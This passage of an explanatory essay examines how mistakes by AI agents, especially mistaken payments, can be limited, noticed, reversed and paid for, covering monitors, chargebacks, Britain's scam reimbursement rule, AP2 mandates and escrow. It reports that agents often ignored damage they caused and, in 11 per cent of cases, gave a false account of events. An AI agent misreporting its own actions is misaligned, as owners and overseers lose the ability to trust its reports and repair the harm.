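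The environment can limit the damage when an agent is stopped late. If the mail service allowed the agent only ten deletions a minute, it would delete about 33 emails in the same 200 seconds. If the agent could only move messages to a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days, and had no permission to empty it, the owner could restore them all within that time.

### Who notices an agent's mistakes

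Agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent had reacted to damage it caused, the agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68 per cent, recognised the harm and apologised in 21 per cent, and gave a false account of events in 11 per cent. Agents did much better in the YoloFS tests, where the file system gave them a list of what each command had changed.

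Users seem to do better. Of those whose reaction was known, 83 per cent noticed file damage at once, but people rarely report damage they haven't found. In 8 per cent of the cases the victim never noticed, and these came mostly from security researchers studying silent leaks of passwords and keys.

People who use agents a lot appear to move from approving actions to watching them. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, gives a figure of over 40 per cent for the most experienced users. These users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. This is consistent with their watching the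 work, but an interruption may only mean that the user has changed her mind. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many mistakes users missed.

The typical turn lasts 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch. The longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch those from start to finish, but an automatic monitor can. Suppose a second AI model reviews each staged email within a minute and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones, while the bookkeeper finds the others after two days on average. Together they would catch just over 80 per cent of mistakes within a one-hour window, compared with 2 per cent for the bookkeeper alone. With the earlier figures for losses and delay, the best window falls from 4.6 days to 1.4.

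As the tests of overlapping gates suggest, though, the bookkeeper may be slower to find the mistakes that the monitor missed.

Someone also has to read an alert and act on it. Nobody at Knight Capital acted on the emails its systems sent, and the Fed's queries to Dhaka went unread because a printer was broken. A monitor is more useful if its warning also keeps the action from becoming final until someone responds. The firm could release ordinary emails after a few minutes and hold any flagged email in the queue until the bookkeeper has answered, even if she is away until Monday.

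## Who bears the cost of a reversal?

When somebody undoes a bad purchase in time, someone else usually pays the buyer's refund. Suppose an agent orders the $200 office chair and the shop delivers it, but it is too tall for the buyer's desk and useless to her. The shop paid $120 for the chair and $20 to deliver it, and the banks took a $6 fee.

The table uses these invented figures to compare each party's position with what it would have been if the agent had never ordered. After the chargeback, the buyer keeps the chair. The banks spend $35 handling the dispute and recover $20 of that from the shop as a penalty. For the escrow refund, the buyer pays $20 to return the chair and a $10 fee that covers the escrow company's costs.

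| | Buyer | Shop | Banks or escrow company | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | −$200 | +$54 | +$6 | −$140 |
| Chargeback | $0 | −$166 | −$9 | −$175 |
| Escrow refund | −$30 | −$20 | $0 | −$50 |

The chargeback moves the buyer's loss to the shop and adds $35 in handling costs. The escrow refund lowers the total because the shop can sell the chair again. If the buyer also returned the chair after the chargeback, the shop would lose $46 instead of $166.

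These losses hurt small merchants most. In a 2023 Visa statement, the owner of two fitness studios in Brooklyn said that losing a dispute costs her the membership fee and a penalty, which can determine whether she makes payroll. Banks lose much less. When a credit card buyer disputes goods that she has not accepted or that did not arrive as agreed, the merchant bears the loss in practice, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin.

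### False disputes

Now suppose the chair fits and the buyer likes it, but she tells her bank that she never ordered it. If the bank believes her, she gets a free $200 chair and the shop loses $166. Payment firms call this first-party fraud.

The widely quoted figures on false card disputes come from card networks and companies that help merchants fight disputes, both of which have a commercial interest in the problem. Visa, for example, offers AI tools that assess disputes and summarise the merchant's evidence.

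The best independent figures cover bank transfers in Britain. Frontier Economics, which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator hired to evaluate its scam rules, collected payment firms' data on claims from customers who said a fraudster had tricked them. The firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value, and 0.2 per cent by number, because the customer had invented the scam.

These rates are minimums, because a firm can reject a claim on this ground only if it has evidence. A few firms told Frontier Economics that they suspected a rise in false claims but could not prove it. False card disputes may also be more common than false scam claims, because a cardholder may only have to deny making a purchase, while someone claiming to be a scam victim has to describe a fraud and may have to agree to a police report.

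### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers. The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and some charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, and the receiving bank pays half of the reimbursement. If a customer pays £5,000 for a car that does not exist and her bank deducts the full excess, she gets back £4,900 and each bank pays £2,450.

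The rule, like the power to delay suspicious transfers, can help a small firm that receives a forged invoice but not one that overpays the right caterer. Its definition of a scam refers to a deceived consumer, and it is unclear whether that includes a consumer whose agent was deceived.

Estimates of how much victims get back differ because they cover different losses. Frontier Economics found that the share of scam losses reimbursed rose from 54 to 65 per cent by value, but its figures include losses outside the rule, such as payments to crypto exchanges. For claims within the rule, the share is 97 per cent, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims recovered 88 per cent, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. That implies losses of about £240 million a year. Frontier Economics'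 estimate for 2025 is much higher, at £350 million, so the regulator's figure evidently leaves out many scams.

The rule seems to have made banks more careful. Before it, a receiving bank had little financial reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. The value of scams fell by 21 per cent, as mentioned earlier, and Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52 to 94 per cent after the rule came in. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23 per cent at most, and some did not cut them at all.

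Firms with unusually high rates one year often improve the next anyway, so the rule may explain only part of the improvement. But many firms told Frontier Economics that the rule had prompted or sped up their new controls. Banks as a group now pay about as much in reimbursement as before, because the fall in fraud has offset the higher reimbursement rate.

Some fraudsters may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses from international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule reduces domestic scam losses by £73 million a year and costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and administration. If all of the £39 million rise in international scams were displaced domestic fraud, the saving would shrink to £34 million, less than the cost to firms. It is unlikely that all of it was displaced,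 and domestic fraud might have grown without the rule, but possible displacement makes the net benefit less certain than it would seem from the fall in domestic fraud alone.

### Did customers become careless?

A customer who expects her bank to reimburse her has less reason to check whom she is paying. Economists call this moral hazard. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The story so far*, the excess and an exception for grossly negligent customers were meant to counter it.

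Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Firms rejected only about 3 per cent of claims by value for lack of care. This low rate is weaker evidence of careful customers than it looks, because firms said it was hard to reject claims on this ground even when they thought a customer had been careless.

In January 2025, only 24 per cent of consumers knew that the rule existed, so most could not have become careless because of it. A firm that runs an AI agent, by contrast, will probably read the refund terms before deciding how closely to watch the agent. The British results therefore support making banks liable for fraud, but they are weak evidence of how a firm would behave if its agent's actions were easy to undo.

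### Recording what the user authorised

Dividing the loss from an agent's mistake requires knowing what the agent was allowed to do. Banks usually cannot tell this. PYMNTS reports in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for creating that record. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, took on its further development in April 2026. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent could buy the chair in four steps:

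1. The shop sends the agent an order with the chair and the price, and signs it digitally so that nobody can alter it unnoticed.
2. The agent passes the order to a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls instead of a language model. The screen shows the buyer what she is about to approve.
3. She signs two documents, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate goes to the shop and the Payment Mandate to the firms that handle the payment. A digital fingerprint ties both to the shop's order.
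4. The shop and the payment firms check their mandates and send back receipts.

If the buyer will not be available to approve the order, she can sign conditions in advance, such as "a black office chair for no more than $200, by Friday". The agent later signs the order, and the shop must check that it meets her conditions. The agent may reuse those conditions only if the first order was refused, so it could not place ten separate orders for chairs. It could still put ten $20 chairs in a single order unless she had limited the number.

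A seller that doubts it can satisfy the buyer can require her to return to confirm the purchase. An earlier version of AP2 gives the example of an agent told to buy two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000. If three kinds of seat match those instructions, the seller can ask the buyer to pick one. The seller loses some impatient customers this way but has fewer disputes.

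Other schemes also restrict what the agent can spend. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a review of payment rules by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI that gives the agent a payment token valid for only one merchant and one total amount. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant verify that an approved agent is acting for a known consumer.

### Who answers for a wrong purchase

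AP2 produces evidence for disputes, but the payment networks decide who wins them. Visa has gone furthest in writing rules. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agents' purchases to 18 April 2026. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, says the rules require the cardholder to define the agent's payment instructions and make her responsible for its actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

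The table shows how four disputes over the chair might end under these rules. AP2 does not determine these outcomes, and no court has tested them.

| What went wrong | What the AP2 record would contain | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The chair never arrives | A valid order, but no proof of delivery | The shop |
| The agent picks a blue chair instead of a black one, and the buyer approves it | Her signature on an order for the blue chair | The buyer |
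| The agent spends $260 without asking, although her limit was $200 | An order that breaks her signed conditions | Unclear |
| The agent picks a chair that is too tall, but within her conditions | An order that meets every condition | The buyer |

The third case is unclear because the rules conflict. AP2 requires the shop to refuse an order that breaks the buyer's conditions, which is a good reason to make the shop pay if it accepts one. But Visa's rule treats the order as the buyer's own.

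The fourth case may turn out to be the most common. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* borrows an example from Goodwin's lawyers, in which an agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller. The ticket is useless because the passenger has only one hour between flights to clear customs and check her bags in again. A signed record protects the seller here because it proves the agent followed instructions.

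Neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for agents' mistakes, so the buyer may then be tempted to report the agent's bad choice as goods "not as agreed". If her bank accepts this, the shop pays for an error it did not make and could not have seen. To avoid paying, the shop would have to show that the chair matched its description, and the signed order would help.

A buyer who pays by debit card has fewer options. FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. Regulation E may not treat this as an unauthorised payment, because the buyer gave the agent access to her account.

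Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them in 2026, so banks have to apply rules written for human buyers. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a way to record users' instructions, and Mastercard has given it to the FIDO Alliance.

American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This moves the loss to American Express, which, unlike the buyer or the shop, can remove an unreliable agent from its register.

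### Stablecoin payments

All of these arrangements rely on a bank or card network to return the money. Agents can also pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. Users send them to each other on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

The crypto company Coinbase designed the x402 protocol for such payments. When an agent requests something from a website, the site replies with a price and the standard web code 402, which means "payment required". The agent signs a stablecoin payment, and the site delivers. The payment settles at once, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a right to reverse it.

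AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample software for paying through x402 while the user is away. If an agent paid $260 this way despite a $200 limit, the buyer could have signed proof of the limit, but no bank would have to act on it. Companies that issue stablecoins can often freeze tokens, though FBT Gibbons notes that most do so only at the request of a court or the authorities. Freezing tokens may therefore help after a large theft, but not when a buyer receives the wrong chair.

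Heath Tarbert, president of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the company was looking at whether transactions could be reversible. He acknowledged that this was in tension with final settlement. Circle's researchers had published a design called Refund Protocol that April, in which a program on the blockchain holds the buyer's payment for a set period. An arbiter can return the money to the buyer or release it early to the seller, but cannot send it anywhere else.

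This is escrow, and its cost falls mainly on the seller. If the program held every payment for 30 days, a shop with monthly sales of $50,000 would always have about $50,000 locked up, compared with $30,000 in the earlier example of a card processor's reserve. Card networks can hold back less because the shop's bank guarantees chargebacks. A blockchain payment has no such guarantee, so an arbiter can return only what is still locked up, unless someone else agrees to cover the rest.

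In 2022, researchers at Stanford proposed a different method in which judges could freeze and return stolen tokens during a fixed period, even if the thief had passed them on. This protects victims better, but an innocent person who accepted the tokens as payment could lose them. She would be in the same position as Bank B, which had already used the money when Bank A revoked its payment.

### Easy undo and careless owners

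Chan and colleagues, who favour shared systems for undoing agents' actions, worry that such systems would cause moral hazard. If owners could easily undo their agents' actions, they would have less reason to monitor the agents, and developers would have less reason to build good oversight tools. Whoever ran the undo system would bear the cost. Merchants might also resist these systems, because they cannot plan their stock if an unpredictable share of orders will be cancelled.

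Suppose a firm's agent makes ten wrong purchases a year that lose $200 each. The bookkeeper could prevent eight of them by reviewing orders, for $600 a year. If the firm bears its own losses, it pays $2,000 a year without the review and $1,000 with it, so it reviews the orders. If somebody else covers every reversal, the firm saves $600 by dropping the review, and whoever covers the reversals loses $1,600 more.

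Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing from insurance. Users could pay a premium for access to the undo, a deductible (a fixed amount per reversal) or a co-payment (a share of each loss). A premium that stays the same however many mistakes the agent makes would not encourage the firm to review its orders. A deductible would, if it is high enough. Let *c* be the yearly cost of reviewing and *n* the number of mistakes that the review prevents. The firm saves money by reviewing if the deductible *d* satisfies

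d > c/n

In the example, this is $600/8, or $75. But a $75 deductible is negligible compared with a mistaken payment of $48,000, and a 50 per cent co-payment would cost the firm $24,000, which could put it out of business. A percentage with an upper limit would avoid both problems.

A deductible cannot make an ineffective check worthwhile. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If the bookkeeper did no better, she would prevent 1.4 of the ten mistakes, and the deductible would have to exceed about $440, more than twice the loss, to make her reviews worthwhile. The firm would rightly stop reviewing, and the deductible would only charge it for mistakes it could not prevent. A deductible works better if the firm can respond by setting limits or buying a more reliable agent.

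Fees could also discourage false disputes, but a small fee does little. If a dishonest buyer gains $200 when she wins and pays a $25 fee when she loses, a false dispute is profitable on average whenever her chance of winning is above one in nine. A much higher fee would deter her, but it would also deter an honest buyer who has lost her receipt.

Limits on spending and reversals cap the loss, whoever ends up paying it. An owner can restrict how much an agent spends and where, and the operator of an undo system could restrict how many reversals each user gets. Chan and colleagues also ask whether access to an undo could depend on how reliable the agent is. Owners of unreliable agents would then have a reason to replace them, although the measure of reliability would have to be hard for developers to game.

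### Making the cheapest preventer pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is the shop if a chair is never delivered, and probably the buyer if the instruction was vague, such as "find me something good". When an agent ignores a clear limit, it is usually the company that provides the agent, because it can fix the fault once for all its customers.

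PYMNTS reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Signed mandates make this more practical because they show whether the agent broke a condition. They help less when the instructions were ambiguous. A provider that had to pay for every disappointing purchase would raise its prices or ask for approval so often that the agent would be little use.

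Splitting the loss between two parties, as Britain does with banks, gives both a reason to be careful but weakens the incentive for each. Suppose a provider could prevent a $200 loss by spending $120. It would spend the money if it bore the whole loss, but not if it bore only $100. A split makes most sense when each side can see signs of trouble that the other cannot, as the sending and receiving banks can.

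Contracts may determine who bears the loss before the law does. TinyFish observes that large merchants can make agent platforms accept the risk, while small ones usually cannot. The firm whose agent pays the caterer $48,000 probably cannot either. Its provider could have prevented the mistake by testing how the agent converts dollars to cents, and the firm could have done so by taking a few minutes to set a payment limit. If the caterer cannot return the money and the contract with the provider excludes such losses, the firm will probably bear the whole $47,520 overpayment.
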